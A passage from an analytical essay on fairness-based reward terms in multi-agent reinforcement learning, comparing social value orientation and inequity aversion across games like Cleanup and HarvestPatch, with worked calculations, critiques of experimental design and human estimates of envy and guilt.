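If the agent and the others earn the same, the angle is 45°. If the others earn nothing, it is 0°, and if only the others earn anything, it is 90°. The designer gives each agent a target angle θ_SVO, and the agent's subjective reward is

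Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ_SVO − θ(R)|

where w sets the strength of the penalty for missing the target. McKee and colleagues compute the angle from smoothed rewards, as in the inequity-aversion experiments.

The penalty depends only on the ratio between the two payoffs. The splits (4, 1) and (400, 100) have the same angle and the same penalty, whereas an inequity-averse agent's penalty would be a hundred times larger for the second split. The ratio becomes ambiguous when payoffs are negative. The agent's own reward also counts in full at every target angle, so a 90° agent still gains 1 for each apple it eats and is not an altruist in the psychologist's sense.

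A 0° agent is slightly rewarded when others do badly, even if its own score stays the same. Suppose it can choose between 4 points for everyone and 4 points for itself with nothing for the others. A purely selfish agent would be indifferent. With angles in radians and w = 0.2, the equal outcome is worth 4 − 0.2 × 0.785 = 3.84 to the 0° agent, and the unequal one is worth 4. The 0° populations that serve as the selfish baseline are therefore not purely selfish.

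### A weighted sum gives a different agent

The ring suggests a simpler reward, and Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use it:

reward = rᵢ cos θ + r̄₋ᵢ sin θ

Both formulas are called social value orientation and both take an angle, but they can lead to opposite choices. Suppose two agents at 45° can each either take 4 points and give each of the others 1, or give everyone 3, including themselves. Let w be 0.2 and measure angles in radians.

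| | (4 for itself, 1 for others) | (3 for itself, 3 for others) | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target angle | 4 − 0.2 × \|0.785 − 0.245\| = 3.89 | 3 − 0 = 3 | (4, 1) |
| Weighted sum | 0.707 × (4 + 1) = 3.54 | 0.707 × (3 + 3) = 4.24 | (3, 3) |

The target-angle agent misses its target by 31° because the penalty is only about a tenth of a point, while the extra income is one point. It would switch to the equal split only if w were above 1.85. These figures assume that the angle in the formula is in radians. McKee and colleagues do not specify the unit, and in degrees the penalty would be 6.2 points, enough to make the agent choose the equal split.

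With angles measured in radians, a w of 0.2 reduces an agent's reward by at most about 0.31 per step. But the penalty recurs on every step, as with the guilt weight of 0.05, and can total as much as 314 over an episode, while agents in the selfish HarvestPatch populations received a reward of about 118 each.

The two formulas also change the prisoner's dilemma in different ways. For a weighted-sum player, fear disappears once θ is above about 14° and greed once it is above about 34°, so beyond 34° the player cooperates whatever the other does. A target-angle player at 45° behaves more like an inequity-averse one, because the formula leaves its reward unchanged in the two equal outcomes and lowers it in both unequal ones, including when it is exploited. In a single round, greed disappears only when w reaches about 2.5, and fear never does. At 45°, the weighted sum therefore describes people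 who want the largest total, while the target angle describes people who want an equal split.

A close relative of the weighted sum adds a multiple α of the whole group's payoff to each agent's own. (This α has nothing to do with envy.) Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, work out how large the multiple must be before mutual cooperation becomes stable. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation and T the payoff for exploiting a cooperator. If T is larger than R, the answer is

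α = (T − R) / (2R − T)

With R = 3 and T = 5, α must be 2. The player then weights its own payoff by 3 and the other's by 2, which gives the same angle, arctan(2/3) ≈ 34°.

Roesch and colleagues also tried the reward in Cleanup and Harvest, where no such formula was practical, so they set α by hand. The group's welfare improved noticeably at α = 100. At that value each agent weights its own apples by 101 and everyone else's by 100, which is almost the same as giving all the agents one common reward. All the agents also shared one network. The result is further evidence that a common reward can work in these games, but it reveals little about the effect of moderate concern for others.

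### Populations of one orientation and of many

McKee and colleagues tested the target angle in HarvestPatch and Cleanup. For each game they trained 12 homogeneous populations, meaning that all agents in a population had the same target. Four populations had a target of 0°, four had 45° and four had 90°. For every episode they drew a new random group of five agents from the population, so no agent could settle into a role that suited four particular partners.

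They also trained 80 heterogeneous populations per game. Here each agent's target came from a bell curve around a population mean between 15° and 75°, with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The weight w was 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup, the values at which altruistic populations earned most in an initial sweep. The table gives the average collective return and equality score after training:

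| Population | Mean target | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homogeneous | 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| | 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| | 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Heterogeneous | 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| | 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| | 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
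| | 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| | 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

Equal regard for self and others did not solve either game. In Cleanup, the 45° populations earned practically nothing, whether homogeneous or mixed. If nobody has any apples, nobody is ahead, and a term that rewards an even split gives no agent a reason to be the first to walk to the river. Returns only rose at 60°, and even there the standard deviation (335) was larger than the mean, so some populations learned to keep the river clean and others did not. (The equality scores of Cleanup groups that earned about zero don't mean much.)

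Homogeneous altruists earned the most in HarvestPatch, but the mixed populations around 75° did best in Cleanup, where they earned more than three times as much as the altruists and shared the reward far more evenly.

### Why the altruists ended up so unequal

McKee and colleagues explain the altruists' equality score of 0.29 in HarvestPatch as a variant of the lazy agent problem. Every agent aims for the others to get the reward, but they cannot all succeed at once because someone has to eat the apples. The agents therefore learn different roles during training. Most serve the group and earn almost no apples, while a few collect the apples that the others make possible.

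The helpers also stay helpers whichever four agents they meet. They may work hard at cleaning or holding back, unlike the idle agents in the usual form of the problem, but they have stopped learning to harvest for themselves.

McKee and colleagues describe the few harvesters as shouldering the "burden" of being selfish, against their own preferences. The formula suggests that the burden is light. Suppose an altruist's four partners each collect 120 apples per episode, about what agents earned in the selfish populations. With w = 0.2 in radians, and leaving discounting aside, the altruist's subjective reward for the episode depends on its own harvest like this:

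| Apples the altruist collects | Subjective reward |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 100 | −39 |
| 200 | −6 |
| 300 | 62 |

For an altruist, the penalty rises steeply with the first apples because they move the angle quickly away from 90°. It then levels off, since it cannot exceed 314, and each further apple adds almost its full value to the reward. An altruist therefore does best by taking either no apples or many, and worst by taking a moderate share. A reward with this shape pushes identical agents toward taking different amounts, even without laziness.

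The calculation explains how the split starts better than why it lasts. Once a single harvester brings in most of 1,500 apples, the others' average is so high that picking a few apples hardly changes the helper's angle, so a helper would gain by harvesting too. Perhaps the helpers are bad at harvesting by then. The table is also evidence that the formula uses radians. In degrees, the penalty could reach 18 points on every step and no altruist would gain by harvesting, yet some of them harvested.

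### Diversity, or a lower angle?

Collective return does not reflect this kind of specialisation, so McKee and colleagues also compared the median return, which stays low if most agents earn little. The mean median return was 27.8 for heterogeneous populations and 15.8 for homogeneous ones in HarvestPatch (p < 0.001), and 14.4 and 4.2 in Cleanup (p = 0.02). Selfish agents in HarvestPatch earned about 118 each, shared almost evenly, so these medians must be on a different scale from the collective returns, and only the comparison between the two kinds of population is informative.

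In the mixed populations, the median rose with the mean target. A wider spread of targets helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the mean was high (p = 0.03), but had no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup (p = 0.30).

McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity breaks the tie, because if some agents are a little less altruistic than others, it is already clear who should eat the apples. They find the same idea in Kelley and Thibaut, who noted that when one person acts to benefit another, the second often does better by following their own given outcomes than by being generous in return.

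That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of the average angle. No homogeneous population had a target of 75°, so the gap between 1938.5 and 563.8 in Cleanup could come from the mix of targets or from most of them being below 90°. The formula gives some support to the second explanation. An agent with a target of 75° has no penalty when it earns 27% of the others' average. Below that level, an extra apple both earns it a reward and lowers its penalty, while every apple raises a 90° agent's penalty. A population of identical 75° agents might well avoid the split into helpers and harvesters.

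Diversity made little difference at 45°, the only mean for which there were both mixed and homogeneous populations. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations earned 764.1 and the homogeneous ones 665.9, but the standard deviation for the mixed populations was 236. In Cleanup, both kinds of population failed. The pooled median tests are also inconclusive, because a third of the homogeneous populations were selfish and another third had the 45° target that fails in Cleanup.

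### Keeping distance and cleaning early

McKee and colleagues picked one successful mixed population per game, whose targets had a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, and observed it for 100 episodes to find out what the agents with high targets did differently. Agents with higher targets ended up in groups where the others earned relatively more, though they behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets specified.

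In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets were less likely to eat the last apple of a patch (p = 0.006). They also stayed farther from other agents (p = 0.016).

In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more waste from the river (p = 0.001) and started cleaning earlier. A group that follows short-term incentives goes to the river when the apples have run out, so McKee and colleagues measured timing by counting the apples an agent could still see when it left the orchard to clean. Agents with higher targets left more apples behind (p < 0.001), even after controlling for how often each agent went to the river.

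McKee and colleagues also count this early cleaning as a convention. The two conventions are probably the study's most interesting result, because the reward has no term for distance or river timing. The designer supplied a preference about how payoffs are divided, and the agents learned what it required in each game. But the evidence comes from comparing agents within two populations chosen for their good performance, so it does not show how the conventions arose or whether populations that fail lack them.

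### Training a selfish agent against varied partners

Three years later, Madhushani and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, asked whether agents with different orientations make good training partners for an agent whose reward has no orientation term. They switched to the weighted sum and dropped the smoothing.

Three of their four games are classic two-player dilemmas played on a map. Players collect green tokens, which stand for cooperating, and red tokens, which stand for defecting. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive the payoffs that their mixes of tokens would earn in a Stag Hunt, a game of Chicken or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on the game. In the fourth game, Externality Mushrooms, five players eat mushrooms that reward the eater, everyone, or everyone except the eater. An orange type reduces the eater's reward by 0.1 and destroys some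 of the mushrooms that give their eater the largest reward.

In the token games, four agents with target angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° carried different mixes of tokens, and those with higher angles carried more green tokens. Four agents without the term carried similar mixes. In the mushroom game, agents with low angles ate the selfish type and sometimes the destructive one, while agents with high angles ate the types that rewarded others.

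Madhushani and colleagues then froze these agents and trained a new, purely selfish learner to best-respond to them. In the Stag Hunt, a learner trained against selfish partners always defected, because its partners always did. One trained against the mixed partners learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, where the best reply is the opposite of the partner's move, the learner tended to cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators. So a selfish learner can learn to cooperate if its partners were designed to care about others and the game rewards matching their moves.

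In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the learner defected against every partner. With the payoffs in the table above, a weighted-sum player cooperates whatever the other player does if its angle is above 34°, and defects whatever the other player does if its angle is below 14°. None of the four angles falls in between, so each partner either always cooperated or always defected, and none punished the learner for defecting. Defection is the best reply to either policy.

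The test was how well each learner did with unfamiliar partners, among them players of tit-for-tat, who copy the other's last move. Scores run from 0 for the worst agent in a scenario to 1 for the best:

| Game | Trained against mixed orientations | Trained against selfish partners | Ordinary selfish agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
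| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

The mixed partners clearly helped only in the Stag Hunt, by a margin of 0.02 over three training runs. A variant that also trained against earlier versions of the partners did better in the mushroom game, but it scored higher there with selfish partners (0.846) than with mixed ones (0.764). Madhushani and colleagues' claim of better generalization "in some situations" is fair. Different orientations reliably produced different behavior, but this variety helped a selfish agent little unless the game already had a cooperative outcome that no player would want to leave.

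### Orientations that change during play

In both sets of experiments, an agent's angle never changes. *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Collins, 2025) describes agents that can depart from theirs. They play a repeated negotiation game, Colored Trails, against random opponents, and each has a baseline policy set by its orientation. An internal number representing mood rises and falls with recent results. After poor results, the agent becomes more likely to act spitefully and try to maximise its lead over the opponent. After good results, it becomes more likely to play a passive strategy that avoids inequality.

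Populations with this mechanism had significantly less inequality than populations with fixed orientations. The mechanism brings the agents closer to the psychologists' view that orientation responds to experience, although the designer still wrote the rule that links results to mood and mood to behavior.

Collins also reports on agents that penalise themselves when they could have helped another agent with little loss to themselves and did not. In a foraging game that rewards sharing at the right moments, these agents learned the best strategy with less training than ordinary learners. The rules for when an agent should help were specific to that game, and Collins is looking for a general measure to replace them.

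## Which idea of fairness each term expresses

Researchers describe both inequity aversion and social value orientation as ways to make agents fair, but fairness has several meanings. An example from Cleanup shows how these meanings differ. Suppose two of the five agents spend the episode cleaning the river, leaving only for quick trips to the apple field, while the other three never clean. By the end, each of the five has eaten 100 apples.

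| Idea of fairness | What it requires | Verdict on this group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equality of outcome | everyone ends with the same | fair |
| Total welfare | the group's total is as large as possible | fair, unless another arrangement yields more than 500 apples |
| Concern for the worst off | the poorest member has as much as possible | fair, unless another arrangement gives the poorest more than 100 |
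| Desert | reward in proportion to work done | unfair, because the cleaners did all the work for the same pay |
| Reciprocity | those who benefit from others' efforts do something in return | unfair, because three agents live off the cleaning and give nothing back |

Equality, total welfare and concern for the worst off depend only on how many apples each agent has, while desert and reciprocity also depend on what each agent did.

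### What a payoff comparison leaves out

Both reward terms depend only on payoffs. If all five agents instead take turns at the river and again end with 100 apples each, both formulas give the same values as before when applied to final payoffs. So neither term, whatever its weights, gives an agent a reason to prefer taking turns to leaving the same two agents at the river.

Smoothed rewards change this slightly because, as Mohamed and colleagues pointed out, an agent that has just cleaned looks worse off than the others. But an agent that stood still for the same time would look just as badly off, because the penalty depends on a recent lack of apples, whatever caused it.

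Of the five ideas, inequity aversion is closest to equality of outcome, seen from one agent's position. It can favor waste, because an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by forgoing apples. In the Take game, envious agents destroyed apples they could not eat themselves. Such waste lowers total welfare and does not benefit the worst-off agent.

A target angle of 45° also expresses equality, but only between the agent and the average of the others. Suppose an agent has 3 apples and the other four have 12, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 3, so the angle is 45° and there is no penalty. An inequity-averse agent in the same position is penalized for being behind one agent and ahead of three.

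The weighted sum can express total welfare, at an angle that depends on group size. In a pair, the angle is 45°. In a group of five, the formula averages the payoffs of the other four, so at 45° an agent's own apple counts four times as much as an apple for any one of them. All five agents count equally only at arctan(4), or about 76°.

Neither approach gives priority to the worst off. The guilt term in inequity aversion comes nearest, because it counts the gap to each poorer agent, but it gives a lead of 4 over one agent the same weight as a lead of 2 over each of two agents.

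Envy can look like reciprocity in Harvest, where the agent that is ahead has usually taken too much, so fining it resembles punishing an offender. But the envy penalty depends on the other agent's wealth, so an envious agent has the same motive to fine one that got rich by starting next to a dense patch of apples.

According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, human groups solved Cleanup by taking turns even though other solutions were available, and they succeeded only when players could tell who was who. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) links taking turns at the river with better group results. The players may have thought that everyone should do their part, or taking turns may just have been the easiest arrangement to check. Either way, they kept track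 of who cleaned, and neither reward term includes that information.

### Combining altruism with equality

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* measured how evenly agents shared the work as well as the apples. The paper went online in July 2026 but has the format and header of a conference held in May 2022, so the work is probably several years older than its posting date. Its reward for a pair of agents is

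u = (α · own^ρ + (1 − α) · other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on the agent's own payoff (again unrelated to envy), and ρ sets how much an uneven split lowers the value. The formula uses expected future payoffs instead of a running total of past ones. With α = 0.5, two possible splits compare as follows:

| Split | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ → −∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 and 2 | 6 | 4.8 | 2 |

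At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, so it ranks outcomes by total welfare. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, its value approaches the smaller of the two payoffs, which expresses concern for the worst off.

The formula doesn't fit the paper's description of agents at ρ = 0 as ignoring inequality, or of agents at the negative extreme as pursuing completely equal rewards. Near ρ = 0 it already favors the even split, and at the negative extreme it gives a split of 5 and 50 the same value as 5 and 5.

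The researchers trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam fails half the time, and ran each method ten times. They set α to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2, so the other agent's payoff had more than twice the weight of the agent's own. Both equality scores in the table range from 0, when one agent gets or does everything, to 1, when the two agents get or do the same amount.

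| Agents | Group reward per step | Equality of reward | Equality of cleaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Both maximise the average reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.0 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.0 |

Of the measured results, those for the inequity-averse pairs most resemble the two cleaners and three eaters. In a pair, a score of 0.60 corresponds to a 70:30 split of the reward, and 0.22 to an 89:11 split of the cleaning. The researchers conclude that inequity aversion evened out rewards mainly by getting the free rider to leave some apples for the cleaner, rather than by getting the pair to clean more. In seven of the ten runs, one agent did almost all the cleaning. The pairs that maximised the average reward divided both the reward and the cleaning even less evenly, as expected, since the average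 doesn't depend on how the total is divided.

With the combined reward, both agents cleaned in nine of the ten runs, although the formula has no term for cleaning. This is probably because agents cannot collect apples while they clean the river, and at a low ρ the reward drops sharply if one agent gets almost no apples. Both agents therefore need time in the field, so both have to clean. If agents could eat while cleaning, nothing in the reward would lead them to share the work.

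The researchers also varied the two parameters separately. Lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 made both rewards and cleaning more equal but left the total amount of cleaning about the same. Lowering α increased the total amount of cleaning, but at very small values of α both equality scores fell sharply.

### When the agents are not alike

A gap in payoffs is a reasonable sign of selfish behavior only if all agents have the same opportunities. Demir and colleagues show what happens when they do not. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, prisoner B has a prior conviction that adds five years to every sentence. Payoffs are years in prison with a minus sign, with A's listed first:

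| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| A defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If A cooperates and B defects, B has exploited A. But A gets three years in prison and B gets five, so comparing their sentences directly makes A look like the one with the unfair advantage.

We calculate that inequity aversion makes this worse. B is behind in every cell, and its defecting always narrows the gap by three years, so envy raises B's gain from defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α. A is always ahead, so guilt lowers A's gain from defecting to 1 − 3β. Once β is above a third, A always cooperates and B always defects, so the stable outcome is the exploitation the term was meant to prevent.

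Demir and colleagues then built unequal versions of two longer games. In their version of Harvest, ten agents pick apples and can fire a beam that removes its target for 25 steps. Five of them earn 1.5 per apple and the other five earn 0.5. Learners with either fairness term had outperformed plain learners when all ten agents were alike.

With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving and the high-reward agents ate the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty for being behind. At their settings (α = 3, decay factor 0.891), a low-reward agent that picks as many apples as everyone else would incur an envy penalty of about 30 times its own income. Picking apples would still narrow the gap, so standing still looks more like a breakdown of learning under a large, constant penalty than behavior the formula rewards.

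Social value orientation with a target of 45° produced higher returns and less conflict, but it introduced a different problem. High-reward and low-reward agents fired equally often, yet the high-reward agents spent more time off the map. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting them. This raises the shooter's reward, because removing a high earner lowers the others' average and brings the shooter's angle closer to 45°. The evidence is indirect, and high-reward agents may also have been easier to hit if they spent more time among the apples.

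The second game, Coins, has two agents and coins in two colors. An agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2. In the unequal version, one agent earns three times as much per coin as the other, and the losses scale in the same way. Plain learners took every coin they could, and their average return fell to zero. Inequity aversion helped somewhat, though less with the high-reward agent, and social value orientation barely improved on plain learning.

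Demir and colleagues propose three repairs and apply them together to both terms. Each repair settles a moral question that the original terms left open.

**Judging each agent against its own range.** Before comparing agents, the repaired term rescales each agent's smoothed reward e:

ê = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

Applying the same idea to the prisoners' sentences gives a symmetric game. Each player gets 0.67 for mutual cooperation and 0.33 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1 and the exploited cooperator gets 0. When B betrays A, B's payoff is now higher than A's.

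On this moral view, agents are treated fairly when they get the same share of what they could have gotten, however little that is. Two agents in Harvest that eat the same number of apples receive no penalty, even if one earns three times as much. The arithmetic in the prison example would be the same if the extra five years came from a biased judge, but the example makes this view seem natural because many people would say that a repeat offender deserves the longer sentence.

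An agent's range also comes from its own history, which may be a poor guide to what it could have achieved. Suppose two agents start from 0. One's running total is now 2, its highest so far, while the other's once reached 20 and is now 10. Their rescaled scores are 1 and 0.5, so the term treats the poorer agent as ahead.

The per-agent multiplier φ expresses the view that agents with more advantages or more influence over the shared world owe more to the group. It scales each agent's α and β, or its w. In Harvest with inequity aversion, φ is 6 for high-reward agents and 4 for low-reward ones.

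The agent with more influence does not always have the advantage. In another version of Coins, when a special agent takes a coin of its partner's color, only coins of its own color appear for the next 25 steps. The special agent has more influence over the game, but its multiplier φ is 8, compared with 13.5 for its ordinary partner. When both agents are selfish, the special agent earns less because its partner collects most of the extra coins. Its lower φ therefore fits a duty based on income rather than influence. Demir and colleagues set these values in advance and suggest that agents could learn them in future work.

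When agents have only local information, each one records the rescaled scores of the agents in its view. For agents out of view, it adopts the most recent estimate held by any agent it can see. Demir and colleagues defend this method on practical grounds, but it also limits whom an agent must treat fairly to those it meets or hears about. The method assumes that agents report their scores truthfully.

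Demir and colleagues use an analogy with taxes to argue for taking differences between agents into account. A tax of the same amount per person falls hardest on the poor, so a fairer system takes more from those who earn more, and societies often expect influential people to contribute more too. The analogy suits the multipliers but fits the rescaling less well, because progressive taxation narrows income gaps, while rescaling removes the pressure to narrow them.

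Someone with another idea of fairness could reject both repairs. To equalise incomes in the unequal Harvest, low-reward agents would have to eat three apples for every one a high-reward agent eats. If each agent's reward is judged against its own range, both groups can eat the same number. Maximising total welfare would mean giving every apple to the high-reward agents, since each apple is worth more to them.

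The repaired terms did better than the originals in all the unequal games. In Coins with unequal rewards, both agents learned to take only their own color under the repaired inequity aversion. In Harvest, the repaired terms raised returns and closed the gap in time spent off the map. The repaired versions included all three repairs at once, so the comparisons do not show how much each repair contributed.

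### Rewards that name their moral theory

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) starts from moral philosophy and labels each reward with the theory behind it. Its agents play 10,000 rounds of a two-player game and learn only from the moral reward, not the material payoff. The last column of the table is our own classification.

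| Agent | Reward in each round | Idea of fairness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | the two players' payoffs added together | total welfare |
| Deontological (duty-based) | −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the last round, otherwise 0 | reciprocity |
| Virtue: equality | 1 − (gap between the payoffs / their sum) | equality of outcome |
| Virtue: kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | none of the five, since it rewards the act whatever others do |

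In the prisoner's dilemma, the utilitarian, deontological and kind agents always cooperated with one another, but a selfish partner exploited them in every run. Two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half of the 100 runs. In Chicken they did so in 40% of runs, even though mutual defection gave each player 1 and mutual cooperation would have given each 4.

Tennant and colleagues found that these agents learn slowly and drift towards cooperation in longer prisoner's dilemma runs. Part of the reason is that mutual cooperation (3 points each) and mutual defection (2 points each) both give an equality reward of exactly 1 under the formula, so an agent that cares only about equality gains nothing by moving the pair from one to the other.

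The deontological reward is the only one here that depends on what the partner did. Such a rule could penalize the three agents that eat while two clean, because they keep defecting against cooperators. But a designer would first have to define cleaning as cooperation, because Cleanup doesn't label it that way. The rule also covers only half of reciprocity, since it forbids exploiting a cooperator but doesn't reward withholding cooperation from a defector, which is why selfish partners could exploit these agents so easily.

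In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used similar rewards to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model. They present the method as an alternative to training on human ratings, which leaves the values implicit. The model played the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, with neutral labels for the two moves. It learned to defect when rewarded with the game's own payoffs. With the deontological reward, it almost never defected against a cooperator, and with the utilitarian reward it reached mutual cooperation.

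Training a model on a reward that clearly expresses a moral theory does not guarantee that it learns the theory. When Tennant and colleagues tested the utilitarian model on other games, it cooperated almost every time, even in a game where the highest joint payoff requires defecting. It had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total payoff. Models also behaved differently when they swapped the meanings of the two labels used in training.

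*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) similarly fine-tunes GPT-4o on the choices that follow from two written-out utility functions, one self-interested and one moral. In *MoralReason* (2025), training a model towards deontological answers raised its score on unfamiliar dilemmas by 0.450 to 0.657. Utilitarian training also worked, but virtue ethics remained difficult.

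Basing a reward on an explicit moral theory makes it easier to see what the designer put into the agents, but not to tell whether the resulting cooperation counts as a discovery. It also makes disagreement easier, because a reader who rejects utilitarianism knows at once what to object to in a utilitarian reward. The moral content of inequity aversion is harder to find in a sum of smoothed gaps between agents' rewards.

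### The measures of success are choices too

Researchers also choose among values when they decide how to score a group. The numbers below are invented, and each row lists the apples of five agents:

| Group | Collective return | Equality score | Median | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | **1.00** | 20 | 20 |
| 0, 0, 50, 50, 50 | 150 | 0.60 | **50** | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 200 | **220** | 0.29 | 5 | 5 |
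| 24, 24, 24, 24, 60 | 156 | 0.82 | 24 | **24** |

Each measure ranks a different group first. Collective return expresses total welfare, the equality score expresses equality of outcome, and the lowest payoff expresses concern for the worst off. McKee and colleagues also compared median return, which ranks first a group in which two agents get nothing, even though those two could be the ones who cleaned the river.

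A report that uses only one measure can therefore miss a failure on another. Collective return alone, for example, would not have shown the inequality among McKee and colleagues' altruistic agents. In the Harvest experiment of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, the selfish agents had the highest equality score, 0.99, but earned 0.49 per step, compared with 0.72 for the new method. That comparison used a single random seed, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

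The measure can also be the same as the reward. Two of the three measures in the 2023 study by Tennant and colleagues, total payoff and equality, are identical to the rewards of the utilitarian and equality agents. The utilitarian agents did well on total payoff, as expected, but so did the deontological and kind agents. The equality agents scored lower on equality than the other moral agents. The third measure was the lowest payoff, which no agent was rewarded for raising. It showed that the selfish and equality agents had reached their goals by lowering their partners' payoffs.

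Of the measures here, only the equality of cleaning depends on how the work was divided. It is 0.25 for the two cleaners and three eaters, while the same formula gives 1 for their apples. It also rests on a value judgment, because it treats an even split of the work as ideal. If the two cleaners received twice as many apples as the others in return for their work, many people would call that fair, but the score would still be 0.25.

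## Choosing the weights: parameter sweeps and human data

Researchers also use these measures before the main experiment to decide how strong the fairness term should be. Hughes and colleagues describe this decision in one sentence, saying that they ran a sweep (training agents at many settings of α and β and comparing the results) and found their strongest results at α = 5 and β = 0.05. They do not list the other settings they tried, report how agents did at them, or specify which game and measure they used for the comparison.

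For each game, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 20 altruists, all with a target angle of 90°, at several values of the weight w. They chose the value with the highest collective return, which was 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup, and used it for every population in the study, including the selfish, prosocial and mixed ones.

A weight that works for altruists may not work for other agents. Populations with a 45° target did little better than selfish ones, but McKee and colleagues tested them only at these small weights. By the earlier arithmetic, an agent with a 45° target prefers a (3, 3) split to (4, 1) only if w exceeds 1.85. A larger w might not have helped in Cleanup, where nobody is ahead until someone has cleaned, but it could have changed the result in HarvestPatch.

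The choice of weight can also depend on the measure used to compare settings. McKee and colleagues chose w for their altruists by collective return, and in HarvestPatch those altruists had very unequal returns. Comparing settings by median return or equality might have led to a different weight and more equal groups.

### What selecting on the outcome does to the claim

A sweep can favor a setting by luck, because agents explore at random and two training runs at the same setting can end very differently. If the weights made no difference and a researcher tried 25 settings once each, the best would still score about two standard deviations above the average. The remedy is to train again at the chosen setting with new random seeds and report only the new runs. McKee and colleagues compared settings over several runs and trained new populations afterwards, so luck probably plays a small part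 in their main results. Hughes and colleagues do not say whether their published curves come from new runs.

When researchers sweep over strengths of inequity aversion and keep the best setting, they show only that agents cooperate at some strength, even if the result repeats every time. To support the general claim that inequity-averse agents cooperate, they would have to show how wide the range of successful settings is, which Hughes and colleagues do not report.

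A parameter sweep can also bring the group's interest back into the reward design. Hughes and colleagues reject agents that maximise a joint reward as a baseline, because a joint reward "assumes away the problem of emergent altruism". Their inequity-averse agents learn from their own subjective rewards, which don't include the group's total. But if the researchers judged the settings by how well the group did, they chose those subjective rewards, and therefore which agents to report, according to the group's success.

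The cooperation is real even though the researchers chose the weights with a sweep. Choosing one of 25 settings adds less than 5 bits of information (log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6), far too little to specify a policy for the polluted river environment. A sweep could not have specified that two agents would clean while the others ate, or that agents with high target angles would keep their distance in the orchard. The agents learned these behaviors in training, so it is fair to say that the *form* of their cooperation emerged. It is much less fair to say that cooperation itself emerged, since the researchers kept the settings at which agents cooperated.

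Researchers could avoid this difficulty by choosing the weights without looking at the results. They could set the weights in one game and test them in another, or take them from measurements of people.

### Measuring envy and guilt in people

The second way to choose the weights, using human data, draws on the usual defence of these terms, which is that people really have such preferences. Hughes and colleagues motivate their agents' design by noting that many people, though not all, are averse to inequity. Since 1999, economists have also tried to measure how strong that aversion is.

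Fehr and Schmidt started from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the total is 1 and the responder is offered a share s below one half. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s), because the proposer ends up ahead by 1 − 2s, and rejecting is worth 0. The responder is therefore indifferent when α = s/(1 − 2s). Someone who refuses anything below a quarter of the total has an α of 0.5, and someone who insists on at least a third has an α of 1.

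For β they used the proposers. A proposer with a β above 0.5 offers half, as in the dictator game. About 40% of proposers offered half, so Fehr and Schmidt gave 40% of people a β of 0.6. Their full distribution was:

| Share of people | α (envy) | β (guilt) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 |

The table assumes that the people with the most envy also have the most guilt. The ultimatum data could not establish this because they did not include the same person in both roles. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, tested the assumption by having the same 72 people play four different games for money, and excluded 11 who gave inconsistent answers.

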